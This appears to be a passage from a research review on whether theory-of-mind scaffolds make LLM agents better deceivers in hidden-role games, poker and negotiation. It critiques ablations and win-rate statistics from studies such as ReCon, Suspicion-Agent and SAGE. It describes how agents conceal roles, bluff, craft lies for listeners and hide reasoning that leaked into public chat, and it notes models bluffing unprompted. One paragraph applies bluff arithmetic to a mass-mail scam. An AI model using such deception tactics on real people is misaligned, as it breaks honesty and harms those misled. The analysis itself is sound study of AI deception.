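The Claude 2 results are a partial check for the good side, because the model apparently handled both stages itself. Over about 40 games, ReCon raised its win rate from 45.0% to 73.7%. That gain of 29 points is less than half of ChatGPT's, but it shows that the scaffold can help honest players without a stronger model doing the rewriting.

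Wang and colleagues also removed parts of ReCon one at a time. The table gives the p-value for comparing each version with chain-of-thought. Values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

| Version | Good side, ChatGPT | Good side, Claude 2 | Evil side, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ReCon | 0.00003 | 0.048 | 0.0016 |
| Without the role guess | 0.032 | 0.65 | 0.011 |
| Without the predicted reaction | 0.043 | 0.34 | 0.0074 |
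| Without the whole refinement stage | 0.018 | 0.083 | 0.55 |
| Without the whole formulation stage | 0.0005 | 0.53 | 0.0074 |

For evil players, removing the second-order step, in which they predict how others will hear their draft, makes little difference. They still beat chain-of-thought if they revise the draft without that prediction. If the entire refinement stage is removed, there is no longer evidence of any advantage.

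With samples of this size, the p-values allow a rough estimate of the win rates. If each version played 18 to 20 games against the same baseline, a p-value of 0.0074 corresponds to evil winning roughly 60% of games, and 0.55 to roughly 25%. Full ReCon won 70.6%. The second-order step would then add about 10 points to a deceiver's win rate, too few to distinguish from zero in so few games, while the whole refinement stage would add about 45.

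So the deceivers seem to have benefited mainly from writing a second draft. But the revision stage also introduced GPT-4 and instructed the agent to look for changes that would improve its chances of winning, tactical advice that the bare chain-of-thought agent did not get at the same point. GPT-4 may also have considered the audience while revising, whether or not an earlier step asked it to. The ablation therefore tests the value of writing the prediction down, and can't rule out that the model was taking the listeners' perspective anyway.

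The explicit perspective steps look more useful for good players. By the same rough conversion, removing either the role guess or the predicted reaction would cut the ChatGPT players' win rate on the good side from 83% to about 45%. This fits the game, since good players have to work out who is on which side, which evil players know from the start. It is also the best support in the data for the claim that ReCon suits honest players, because the steps that model other players helped them more.

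The second benchmark, BigTom, consists of questions about people with mistaken beliefs. In one story, Noor thinks a pitcher holds oat milk after a coworker has replaced it with almond milk. A LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters scored 0.73 on average after ReCon's formulation stage and 0.84 after refinement. The task doesn't require the model to deceive anyone, so refinement evidently does more than improve lies.

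An outside comparison was less favorable to ReCon. *Strategist* (2024) tested an adapted version against an agent that improves its own strategies through tree search. The adapted ReCon won 38.9% of games (±5.5). ReAct, a simpler method that prompts a model to think before acting, won 47.5% (±2.5) against the same agent and used less than a quarter as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). The adaptation consisted of asking the agent to contemplate recursively, so it may have left out whatever made the original work, including the GPT-4 revision.

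### Honest players keep secrets too

The good side can win without catching a liar. *AvalonBench* (2023) reports that evil won 83.3% of games played entirely by GPT-3.5 agents, close to the 85% in the ReCon study. Evil won 48.3% of all games by sabotaging quests and another 35% by identifying Merlin after the good side had completed three quests. More than two-fifths of evil's wins therefore came from Merlin, a good player, failing to stay hidden.

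ReCon directly addresses that weakness. Wang and colleagues describe a Merlin who knows that Player 1 is the Assassin but proposes a team that includes Player 1 anyway, to avoid looking too well informed. They present this as sound strategy, which it is within the game, but it is also deception, because Merlin is deliberately leading the others to think he has no special knowledge. The same skill counts toward the honest side's score when Merlin uses it and toward the deceivers' score when Morgana does. The 68-point gain for good players therefore combines better detection and better concealment in unknown proportions.

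Wang and colleagues measured concealment directly, but only for good players. They collected prompts from 20 games and generated more than 2,300 answers using ReCon, chain-of-thought and two reduced versions of ReCon. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt on concealment, logic, contribution to the team, persuasiveness, information and creativity. It rated full ReCon above chain-of-thought on every measure. ReCon's lead in persuasiveness was smaller than expected because agents that thought before speaking gave shorter answers and made fewer rousing appeals.

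Removing either perspective step from full ReCon lowered all six scores. When the agent lacked one of the two stages, removing a perspective step lowered nearly every score except concealment. Wang and colleagues conclude that perspective-taking protects secrets only when the agent has both stages. A plausible reason is that an agent that has just written out everyone's identity has more to reveal by accident, and needs a revision to catch it.

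These scores depend on GPT-4's judgment. Twelve people familiar with Avalon reviewed 216 of its comparisons and agreed with 73% of them. But the survey showed them GPT-4's verdict first and asked how much they agreed, which tends to produce more agreement than asking for an independent choice.

### How current models play evil without ReCon

Newer models can adopt patient strategies without any scaffold for modeling other players. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) ran 188 Avalon games between GPT-5.1 agents. Each agent's prompt included its role and the public record. Evil players were also told to "deceive and create confusion while appearing trustworthy", and decided for themselves whether to sabotage.

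Ellawela varied how long the model reasoned before each decision, from an average of 7.5 seconds at the low setting to 107 seconds at the high one. Evil players let early quests succeed to gain trust in 75% of 12 five-player games with medium or high reasoning, compared with 36% of 76 games at the low setting. The size of the increase is uncertain because the medium and high settings had only six games each, and the figures measure use of the tactic, not wins. Still, longer general reasoning seems to produce some of the behavior a designer might want from an explicit model of the listener.

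Ellawela also used 120 of these games to test what happens when every agent keeps notes on how the others behaved in past games. Across all group sizes, from five to ten players, evil won 48 of 60 games without the notes and 40 of 60 with them. This drop from 80% to 67% could be chance, but it is about the same size as the drop when both sides used ReCon. Gao and colleagues found a similar decline in Werewolf when both sides received role estimates. In these games, giving every player more information about the others tends to reduce the deceivers' initial advantage.

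Differences between current models are harder to judge. In *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several models against GPT-5.4 in a five-player version of Avalon. The table shows how often each model won.

| Model | As evil | As good |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.3% (±15.9) | 51.9% (±17.7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% (±20.0) | 28.1% (±14.9) |
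| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.6% (±20.9) | 31.2% (±15.3) |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% (±17.9) | 18.5% (±10.2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.4% (±20.9) | 37.5% (±15.9) |

GPT-5.4's 92.3% win rate as evil probably represents 12 wins in 13 games. GPT-5.4 also played against itself. If it filled every seat, the games in which Wu and colleagues scored it as a good player are equally informative about how it does as evil. The percentages fit 27 such games, of which evil won 13. Across all 40 games, evil would have won 25, or 62.5%. That is close to the 60% that Ellawela found for GPT-5.1 in five-player games and well below the 83% to 85% for GPT-3.5, although the versions of the game differ. Larger models were not clearly better at playing evil here. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B as evil, but had the lowest win rate as good.

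More recent work with ReCon has focused on detecting deception. Saad and colleagues had GPT-5.4 play an investigator and write its reasoning once in ReCon's format and once in ReAct's. An AI judge scored the ReAct versions slightly higher, 3.9 out of 4 against 3.8, but chose the ReCon version in 64% of pairs, mostly when both had perfect scores and it had to break the tie. The chosen versions correctly named both evil players by the end of 93% of games. That figure overstates the investigator's accuracy, because the judge knew the true roles and used them to break ties.

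Unassisted models did worse on 25 games Saad and colleagues set aside for testing. Claude Opus 5.5 identified exactly the two evil players in 18 games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 12. Random guessing would succeed in about 4. A deceiver using ReCon would try to adapt its lies to the investigator's suspicions, but the evil players in these games could not, because language models had written the dialogue to fit assigned tactics.

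## Werewolf and similar games: guessing roles helps the deceivers more than the detectors

ReCon made evil players in Avalon more successful against prepared opponents, but it combined role guesses with predicted reactions and a rewrite, so the gain can't be attributed to role guesses alone. An experiment in Werewolf separated the role guess from the tactic based on it. With the guesses, wolves won more often and villagers won less often. This result is tentative because each condition had only about 30 games, and a larger Werewolf study suggests the opposite.

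### Scoring every player, then supporting or attacking

*Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (Nakamori, Huang and Cheng, 2025) uses an eight-player version of the game with two wolves, who know each other's roles. The village includes a seer, who can check one player's role each night, and a doctor, who can protect one player from the wolves. The village wins by removing both wolves, and the wolves win once they equal the villagers in number.

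Researchers at Kyoto University added two steps to a basic agent. First, the agent writes down its evidence about every other player and scores how likely that player is to be a werewolf, villager, seer or doctor, from 0 (certainly not) to 4 (certainly). Then it picks one of two prewritten tactics. A supporting agent agrees with likely allies and defends them. An attacking agent casts doubt on opponents, and a wolf may even pose as the seer. The agent reconsiders its tactic every night, after each debate and after each vote.

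Choosing a tactic requires the agent to consider what other players think of it, because the instructions recommend support when others suspect the agent and attack when they already suspect an opponent. This is a simple form of second-order modeling. The role scores are a more visible sign of theory of mind, but the agent can assign them without considering what anyone thinks of it.

Nakamori and colleagues gave these steps to one side at a time, while the other side used the basic agent. Every game in the ablation used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

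| Steps given to the tested side | Werewolves win | Villagers win |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 60% |
| Role scores only | 57% | 45% |
| Choice of tactic only | 52% | 80% |
| Both | 60% | 73% |

The paper gives 30 games per cell. The 45% and 52% can't come from exactly 30 games, but both fit 29. On that assumption, the usual calculation gives these changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

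| Comparison | Werewolves | Villagers | Werewolves' change minus villagers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role scores added to the basic agent | +17 (−8 to +42) | −15 (−40 to +10) | 32 (−4 to +67) |
| Role scores added to an agent that already chooses tactics | +8 (−17 to +34) | −7 (−28 to +15) | 15 (−18 to +48) |
| Both steps added to the basic agent | +20 (−5 to +45) | +13 (−10 to +37) | 7 (−28 to +41) |

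Every interval includes zero. The strongest support for the pattern is that it appears both with and without the choice of tactic. Averaging the two comparisons gives a gap of 23 points between the sides, but the interval for that average also reaches just below zero.

The real uncertainty may be larger because the two baseline win rates, 40% and 60%, may come from the same 30 games, which would explain why they add up to exactly 100%. If so, a lucky run for the villagers in those games would have exaggerated both the wolves' gain and the villagers' loss. Allowing for this widens the interval for the 32-point gap to between −11 and +75. Even with separate baselines, the experiment would have needed about 75 games per cell for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

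Unlike role scoring alone, the full method raised both sides' win rates by similar amounts. The villagers did best when they chose tactics without scoring roles. A developer who wanted to help honest players could keep the step where the model considers what the group thinks and drop the step where it guesses each player's role.

The researchers also ran the full method on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Wolves again did best with the full method, but villagers did best with the basic agent. The researchers did not repeat the ablation on Gemini, so we can't tell from those games whether the role scores caused the villagers' weaker results with the full method.

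### Why the same guess might be worth more to a wolf

Nakamori and colleagues attribute the difference to what each side knows at the start. A wolf knows for certain who its partner is, and therefore which six players are its opponents, but not which of them are the seer and the doctor. Guessing correctly lets it kill or discredit the seer early, and it loses little by guessing wrong, since any of the six is a useful victim. The two wolves can also coordinate because they work from the same facts.

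A villager has to find two wolves among seven other players, and two wrong votes can lose the game. If the doctor saves nobody, five villagers and two wolves remain after the first night. If the village then votes out a villager, four are left, and the wolves kill another the next night, leaving three. A second wrong vote makes it two against two, and the wolves win.

The villagers' guesses were also poor. Nakamori and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of an agent's points that went to a player's true role. When that player was a werewolf, the share averaged about 0.30. An ordinary villager who ignored the conversation and spread its points in proportion to the number of each role in play would score 2/7, or about 0.29. Writing down such a guess adds almost no information, but it may make a vague suspicion look like evidence in the agent's next prompt.

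Other models besides this small one also detect deception poorly. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) cites WOLF, another Werewolf benchmark, in which players judged whether a statement was deceptive with about 52% accuracy. WOLF determines the correct answers from speakers' own reports of whether they were deceiving, so the figure is only as reliable as those reports.

The argument makes sense, but the experiment doesn't test it. A test would have to measure how accurately wolves identified the seer, or give villagers better information and check whether guessing roles still hurt them. The Werewolf study by Gao and colleagues comes closest. In that study, the good side won slightly more often with a program's role estimates, and the wolves won less often with them. The difference between the two changes was 16 points in the good side's favor, with an interval from just above zero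 to 31. Better estimates could explain why guessing roles no longer hurt the villagers, but unequal knowledge doesn't explain why the wolves did worse.

The Kyoto researchers also measured how much more accurately villagers identified a wolf after it had used each tactic. When wolves always accused other players, accuracy rose by 0.069 on average in games the villagers won and by 0.007 in games the wolves won. When wolves chose when to accuse, the changes were 0.012 and −0.016. Well-timed accusations seem to expose a wolf less. But the wolves that chose their timing had instructions to accuse when someone else was already under suspicion, so part of the difference may come from those situations rather than from what the wolves said.

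### Secret Hitler: more reasoning, worse fascists

Other hidden-role games give less reason to expect a large gain for deceivers. In the five-player version of Secret Hitler, three liberals face a fascist and Hitler, who know each other. Each round, the players elect a president and chancellor, who secretly choose which policy to enact from a few random cards. The fascist side wins by enacting six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor after three have been enacted.

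In *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B played more than 100 games per setting against four simple bots. The first row shows its win rates with a basic prompt, and the other rows show the change from those rates in percentage points.

| Addition to the prompt | As fascist | As Hitler | As liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (win rate) | 55.2% | 87.6% | 46.8% |
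| Chain-of-thought | −23.3 | −8.7 | −7.8 |
| Memory of its own reflections and choices | +1.2 | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| Chain-of-thought and memory | −19.6 | −5.7 | +3.9 |
| Strategy guide | −20.6 | −0.9 | +2.6 |
| Advice for its role | −1.0 | −11.6 | −4.2 |
| All of these | −10.8 | −7.2 | −6.4 |

Chain-of-thought hurt performance most in the fascist role, which most needs active deception, while memory made almost no difference. But the model played the fascist in only about a fifth of its games, or 20 to 30 per setting, so even a 23-point drop could be due to chance.

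Lies also had little chance of working in this setup, because the bots judged other players by their actions, such as the policies they enacted, and used a language model only to write their chat messages. The chain-of-thought step also came only before actions, not before chat messages. Bauer's results are therefore better evidence that extra reasoning can worsen an agent's moves than that it fails to improve an agent's lies.

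In a separate test that bears more directly on deception, another copy of Llama 3.3 70B guessed the deceiver's role after each round from its messages and actions. Models trained to reason at length hid their roles less well than the others. Some of their private reasoning had leaked into the public chat, sometimes because a length limit cut it off before the model marked where it ended. A scaffold that makes an agent write out whom it is fooling, and how, creates more text that can leak this way.

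The Hitler role required much less cunning. The five models that Bauer compared won between 79.5% and 97.0% of their games in that role, mostly by being agreeable until someone made them chancellor. Language models tend to be agreeable anyway, so these win rates are weak evidence of skill at modeling other players.

### Among Us: impostors who win without persuading anyone

Among Us adds movement and physical evidence. Crewmates do tasks around a spaceship while impostors try to kill them without being seen. When someone reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the players discuss what they saw and can vote to eject a suspect.

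*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) ran 1,100 games with agents based on Llama 3.2 and used Google's Gemini to label deceptive statements. About 91% of these statements were equivocation, meaning vague or hedged remarks, such as a player saying it was "near Storage earlier" but hadn't seen much. Outright falsehoods made up 2%. Impostors won more often than crewmates, but neither equivocation nor any other kind of deception predicted who would win. The odds ratio for equivocation was 1.00, so each additional vague statement left the odds of winning unchanged.

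Equivocation could still be useful. The agents became vaguer in games with more ejections, when suspicion was presumably high. If impostors equivocate most when they are already in trouble, the tactic could help them and still show no association with winning. Milkowski and Weninger also measured only how well ordinary deception works. They did not vary whether agents modeled their listeners, so their results can't show whether such modeling makes deception more effective.

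In a Carnegie Mellon thesis, Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, measured beliefs as well as wins. Across 8,718 games of Among Us with 21 models, each agent privately reported how likely it thought every other player was to be an impostor, once before each discussion and once after it. An impostor's deceptive efficacy is the average fall in the crewmates' suspicion:

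Δ*S* = average over crewmates of (*b*<sub>before</sub> − *b*<sub>after</sub>),

where *b* is the probability that a crewmate assigns to this player being an impostor. If suspicion falls from 0.40 to 0.30, Δ*S* is +0.10.

When models played against copies of themselves, the average Δ*S* was negative for all 21 models, ranging from −0.005 to −0.167, so crewmates left the typical meeting more suspicious of the impostor than before. Two impostors facing four crewmates still won 54% of their games. They won by killing efficiently and surviving until the crew ran out of members or time.

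Games between different models gave similar results. Crewmates' ratings correlated strongly (0.81) with how accurately they identified impostors. Impostors' ratings correlated only weakly with deceptive efficacy (0.22, with an interval that includes zero) and somewhat better with a combined score for kills and survival (0.47). *MINDGAMES* (2026), which evaluates models in four games, reports a comparable problem in Secret Mafia, where a high ranking can reflect surviving other players' blunders as much as strategy. A scaffold could therefore raise a deceiver's win rate without making its lies more convincing, or improve the lies without affecting the win rate.

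Mirakhor concludes that impostors win without successfully deceiving anyone, but the measure can't establish this because discussion also spreads true evidence, such as who was near the body. If suspicion of an impostor rises from 0.30 to 0.35, the impostor may still have lied very well if it would have risen to 0.60 had the impostor stayed silent. Testing this would require running the same meeting with and without the impostor's speech.

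The thesis also reports that models which detected impostors well tended to be less effective at deception, with a correlation of −0.75. These models were playing against themselves, so the better a model was at detection, the harder its opponents were to deceive. The correlation therefore doesn't show that understanding others makes a model a worse liar. Among open models in mixed pairings, larger ones were better at detection but no better at deception.

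None of Mirakhor's ablations isolates other-modeling:

- **Memory.** A structured record replaced free-form notes. It includes a suspicion score for every other player, along with the agent's own movements, its tasks and the events it witnessed. With the record, agents made false claims about where they had been in 8% of their statements, compared with 65% for free-form notes. The comparison removes the whole record at once and covers errors and repetition, with no result for successful deception.
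- **Speech checking.** A program rejected statements that confessed to a kill or claimed impossible knowledge, and made the agent try again. The share of impostors' statements containing a deceptive alibi rose from 18% to 55%. The program thus produced more lies, but the test did not measure whether listeners believed them.
- **Staged debate.** Separating testimony, cross-examination and closing arguments helped crewmates eject impostors. The text puts the improvement at about 22 points, whereas the accompanying chart shows 7.

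The speech checker is most relevant to the question because it prevents impostors from giving themselves away. But it uses fixed rules and a record of the game, without estimating what any listener believes.

### When someone wants to look guilty

In standard Werewolf, an agent can do well just by judging who looks most suspicious, because that player is often a wolf. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) added a Jester, who wins only if the others vote it out. The Jester tries to look guilty, and if it wins, both the wolves and the village lose. Each ten-player game had two wolves, one Jester, six villagers and a doctor.

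Across 60 games with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, the wolves won 5, the village 22 and the Jester 33. GPT-4.1's wolves helped vote the Jester out on the first day in 60% to 70% of games, although their prompt included a warning that a suspicious player might be the Jester. DeepSeek's wolves made this mistake in 20% to 30% of games and Llama's in 30% to 40%.

The Jester does not fully explain the wolves' poor record, since GPT-4.1's wolves also lost all 11 games in a control without one. The villagers' results changed far more, falling from 11 wins in 11 games to about 35% once the Jester joined. The wolves' votes, which worked directly against their own interest, are better evidence of poor modeling than their win record.

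These votes also fit the argument from unequal starting information. A wolf knows who its partner is, but it has no private knowledge that helps it tell a Jester from a villager who just looks suspicious. When another model read the transcripts and guessed the roles, it identified the Jester 25% of the time, no better than picking one of the four roles at random, and taking a wolf's point of view barely helped. If wolves have an advantage in using role guesses, it should shrink when the role that matters is one they have to infer like everyone else.

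Taking notes between games did help two models play the Jester. In one condition, each model wrote down lessons after each game for its next game in that role. In some notes, the models distinguished carefully between audiences. DeepSeek, for example, wrote about voting in a way that looks like a wolf's without seeming loyal to the village. With the notes, the Jester's wins rose from 3 to 7 in 10 games for DeepSeek and from 4 to 6 for Llama, but fell from 7 to 6 for GPT-4.1.

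Those samples are tiny, and each named player kept the same role throughout, so Mittal repeated the test on GPT-4.1 with shuffled roles and about 30 games per condition. The Jester's win rate rose from 63% to 93%, a gain of 31 points (95% interval 12 to 50). This is stronger evidence that a deceiver improved than anything in the Kyoto ablation, but the cause is less clear. The notes mixed tactical advice with observations about how others would react, and no Jester was given the advice alone for comparison.

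## Poker: second-order modeling and bluffing

In hidden-role games, a win may reflect good lying, luck with the evidence or an opponent's blunder. A poker bluff is easier to evaluate because it is a single bet, and a player who knows how often the opponent folds can calculate its value.

### When a bluff pays

Suppose the pot holds 10 chips in the last round of betting, and Ben has a hand that cannot win if the players show their cards. He can give up and gain nothing, or bet 5 chips and hope that Ana folds. If she folds with probability *f*, he wins the pot *P* that often and loses his bet *B* the rest of the time. His expected gain is

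*f* × *P* − (1 − *f*) × *B*,

which is positive when *f* is greater than *B*/(*P* + *B*). Here that is 5/15, or one-third. If Ben estimates that Ana folds half the time, he should bluff, because he gains 2.5 chips on average. If he estimates 20%, a bluff loses 2 chips on average and he should give up.

For this, Ben needs only a first-order model of how Ana responds to bets. Second-order modeling helps when her response depends on what she thinks of him. For example, if she has just caught him bluffing, she will probably fold less often than she has in the past.

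### Bluffing without a model of the opponent

Ben can also bluff without estimating anything about Ana, by playing a Nash equilibrium strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. Suppose half of Ben's hands are certain winners and half are hopeless. His equilibrium strategy is to bet every winner and one-third of the hopeless hands, so that one bet in four is a bluff. If Ana calls, she wins 15 chips a quarter of the time and loses 5 the rest of the time, so on average she does no better or worse than if she folds.

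The table shows Ben's average income per hand, in chips.

| Ana's response to a bet | Ben bluffs at the equilibrium rate | Ben always bluffs | Ben never bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folds half the time | 6.67 | 7.50 | 6.25 |
| Folds one-third of the time (her equilibrium) | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Never folds | 6.67 | 5.00 | 7.50 |

A player who uses the equilibrium strategy earns the same whatever Ana does. A player who models her correctly can earn more by bluffing more if she folds too often, or by not bluffing if she folds too rarely. If she plays her own equilibrium strategy, Ben gains nothing by modeling her.

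Programs can find such strategies through counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), in which a program plays itself many times and shifts toward the actions that would have worked better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, computed a near-equilibrium strategy that, in one opening position, checks 92.4% of the time and bets 7.6% against any opponent. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) compared a CFR program with one that learned by trial and error. Both bluffed without being taught to deceive, and the CFR program bluffed more often, with about the same success rate. Bluffing is therefore not evidence that a program models other players.

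### Suspicion-Agent's three ways of planning

*Suspicion-Agent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether modeling the opponent improved GPT-4's play in Leduc Hold'em, a small form of poker. The deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Players get one private card each and bet in two rounds, one before and one after a public card is revealed. A player whose card matches the public card wins; otherwise, the higher card wins. The winner gains between 1 and 14 chips.

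The scaffold has three planning modes:

- **No modeling.** The agent reviews earlier games, works out why it won or lost, lists possible plans and estimates how likely each is to win. It treats all of the opponent's possible actions as equally likely.
- **First-order.** The agent also describes how the opponent tends to play each card. It then assigns probabilities to the opponent's possible cards and predicts the response to each plan.
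- **Second-order.** The agent also considers when its actions are likely to influence the opponent, and what the opponent, who sees only those actions, believes about how it plays each card.

In one second-order example, the agent holds a jack, the worst card, and the opponent has just called. The agent estimates a 70% chance that the opponent also holds a jack, and an 80% chance that an opponent with a jack would fold to a raise. It multiplies these to get a 56% chance of a fold. Since it expects to win 3 chips if the opponent folds and lose 3 otherwise, it raises when the chance of a fold is above 50%, as it is here.

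The agent's reasoning has the right form, but its estimate is wrong. It had noted that this opponent calls with 70% of jacks, 40% of queens and 20% of kings. It then took 70% as the chance that a caller holds a jack. Because the agent held a jack itself, only one jack remained, along with two queens and two kings, so Bayes' rule gives 37%. The agent also left out queens, though it expected the opponent to fold them 40% of the time. Correcting both mistakes lowers the chance of a fold to 46% and turns the expected gain of 0.36 chips into a loss of about 0.2. Raising may still have been the best move, because the agent had wrongly counted folding its own hand as free.

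### What each order of modeling added

Guo and colleagues played each mode for 100 games against DMC, a program trained through self-play, and against a CFR program. In the first version of *Suspicion-Agent* (2023), the agent's total winnings in chips were:

| Planning mode | Against DMC | Against CFR |
|---|---|---|
| No modeling | −72 | −94 |
| First-order | −26 | −10 |
| Second-order | +24 | +37 |

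The revised version replaced CFR with CFR+, an improved form of the algorithm, and the agent lost instead of winning. It lost 89 chips with no modeling and 22 with second-order modeling.

Its style changed too. Without modeling, it called and checked the most. With first-order modeling, it raised more but also folded more than in either other mode. With second-order modeling, it raised most often, including with weak hands when DMC had checked. Guo and colleagues compare raise rates across all hands, weak and strong, so the evidence that the extra raises were bluffs comes mainly from their examples.

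The agent bluffed selectively, however. It raised less often against two other programs, DQN and NFSP, which never folded. Its largest win, 142 chips, came against NFSP. As in the bottom row of Ben's table, modeling this opponent well meant deceiving it less.

The CFR+ result also suggests that some of the improvement had little to do with deception. An opponent close to equilibrium leaves almost nothing to exploit, so the agent could hardly have gained 67 chips by outguessing it. More likely, the agent without modeling was making mistakes that lost it chips, such as calling too often, and the extra steps reduced them. The gain against DMC is more likely than the CFR+ gain to have come from successful bluffing.

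Luck is a serious problem in either case. Suppose a single game's result has a standard deviation of 4 chips, which is plausible for payoffs of this size. The 95% margin on the difference between two 100-game totals is then about 111 chips, more than the 96-chip improvement against DMC. Combining the results against DMC and CFR+ gives an improvement of 163 chips with a margin of 157, so the components together probably helped, but the ablation can't show how much each order contributed.

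Tests of other language models raise the same doubt. Guo and colleagues attribute GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 partly to better theory of mind. Yet GPT-3.5 won 49 chips from DMC with the same scaffold, more than GPT-4's 24, and four small open models won between 23 and 82. Either this test doesn't require much theory of mind or 100 games are too few to detect the difference.

Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) treat variance as a fundamental problem in evaluating poker agents, and their *GTO Wizard Benchmark* uses a statistical method to reduce the effect of luck. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* benchmark relies on a large sample instead, with 17 models playing 20,000 hands.

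Two features of the design could also have inflated the effect:

- **Tactical hints.** The planning prompt reminded the agent that it could speak or keep silent "to confuse your opponent". Talk could not have affected these card-playing programs, but the reminder may have encouraged bluffs. The second-order question about when the opponent is open to influence is also close to advice about when to bluff.
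- **Revealed cards.** The agent saw the opponent's card after every game, even if the opponent had folded. Players at a real table rarely get such complete feedback. Without it, the agent won 51 chips from DMC and lost 42 to CFR+, so it did not need the revealed cards to beat DMC.

### Later poker agents

Chen and colleagues retested Suspicion-Agent in three games against six styles of opponent, including reckless, timid and near-equilibrium players. Leduc Hold'em and Liar's Dice involve bluffing about hidden cards or dice. In Goofspiel, the players start with the same bidding cards and bid simultaneously for prizes, so neither has a secret hand to misrepresent.

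Their own scaffold, SAGE, gives the language model an equilibrium recommendation, an estimate of the opponent's style, and ideas drawn from past games. The last two columns show how much SAGE's average payoff fell when they removed either the recommendation or the style estimate.

| Game | Plain model, payoff per game | Suspicion-Agent, payoff per game | Loss without equilibrium advice | Loss without opponent estimate |
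|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc Hold'em | +0.778 | +0.717 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Liar's Dice | +0.217 | +0.222 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Goofspiel | +1.444 | +2.247 | 0.33 | 0.97 |

In the two bluffing games, Suspicion-Agent did no better than the plain model, and SAGE gained more from equilibrium advice than from knowing the opponent's style. Modeling the opponent helped most in Goofspiel, where players have nothing to bluff about. The Leduc comparison is imprecise, since each method played 360 games and the margin of error on a difference would be about 0.6 chips if the standard deviation is again 4. But it doesn't support the large gains in the original ablation. In Liar's Dice, Suspicion-Agent also used about 38 times as many tokens as the plain model, mostly to reason about the opponent.

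The weak results may be partly because language models predict their opponents badly. Chen and colleagues found that a model's estimate of the probability of an opponent's next move could range from 10% to 90% in the same situation. An agent whose estimate of the chance of a fold varied that much would sometimes bluff and sometimes give up on the same evidence.

In Lin and Hou's study, Claude agents bluffed using notes about particular opponents. One agent noted that an opponent folded to aggression late in a hand, then bet a weak hand three times and forced a fold. Lin and Hou checked 56 of the labels in these notes. Only 55% were right about the direction in which the opponent differed from the other players, which is no better than chance for a sample of that size, though more emphatic labels tended to describe more unusual players. They also found no reliable effect of notes on how unevenly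 the chips were divided at the end. It therefore remains unclear whether bluffs based on notes were any better than simple ones.

Bluffing well is also different from winning. In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) had seven models play 1,000 hands of no-limit Texas Hold'em. They scored bluffing by whether a bet on a weak hand was intentional, suited to the situation and successful, and another language model judged intent. Grok 4 scored highest on both bluffing and reading opponents, which fits the idea that the two skills go together. But it won 3,705 chips, while Claude Opus 4.6 won 15,730. In a separate test, GPT-5.4's result was 115 chips per session higher with notes from earlier sessions, and Kimi K2's was 109 lower, but neither difference was statistically significant with ten sessions per condition.

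Language models have also made more basic mistakes. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that language models lost to traditional poker algorithms and sometimes acted against their own reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that in a small version of Liar's Poker, a game of bidding on hidden digits, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 generally assumed nobody was bluffing. Their bids followed the digits they held so closely that they gave information away. Even bluffing at random, at a fixed rate, might improve such an agent's play.

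### Does a bluff count as deception?

*Learning to Bluff* (2007) describes two views of bluffing, as playing the odds and as psychology. Ben's equilibrium strategy fits the first. If Ana knows his strategy, she correctly believes that a quarter of his bets are bluffs. He has hidden his cards without giving her a false belief, much like the simulated buyers who all took the apple. If he bluffs more because she folds too often, he may be relying on her mistaken belief that he rarely bluffs. That would be closer to deception as Saad and colleagues define it, though she might fold only because she is cautious.

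Poker also reveals little about a model's propensity to deceive, because the rules allow bluffing and players expect it. Free conversation during a game is somewhat more informative. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player strategy game, models could exchange non-binding messages, and their prompts described only the rules. Some still claimed strength they did not have. Near the end of games they were losing, MiMo 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro bluffed in about half of their messages, while Gemini Flash 3.5 and Qwen 3.7 Max almost never did. Winners and losers bluffed at similar rates. These models deceived without being told to, but they were still playing a competitive game and might behave differently with a user who expected honesty.

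Skill at bluffing in poker may not carry over to ordinary life either. A poker player chooses among a few actions, sees the result within minutes and can count how often an opponent folds. Qi and Vul argue in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind* that the games studied in game theory have been too simple to require theory of mind, which becomes useful when the game itself keeps changing. Results from poker may therefore understate how much modeling other agents could help a deceiver in ordinary life, where the listener, the topic and the stakes all vary.

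The bluffing formula also applies outside poker, with *P* as the gain from a successful lie and *B* as the loss from a failed one. A mass-mailed scam that costs a cent per email and takes $1,000 from each victim breaks even if about one email in 100,000 succeeds. A supplier who would lose a valuable customer if caught in a lie needs a much higher chance of success, and has far more reason to work out what that customer will believe.

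## Negotiation: knowing what the other side wants without profiting from it

Poker agents often guessed wrong about their opponents, so their results can't show what an agent would do with a correct model. In an experiment at the software company Salesforce, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues gave negotiating agents an accurate list of what the other side wanted and told them how to exploit it (*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, 2026). The agents understood the list, but having it did not reliably get them better deals.

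### A car sale with ten terms

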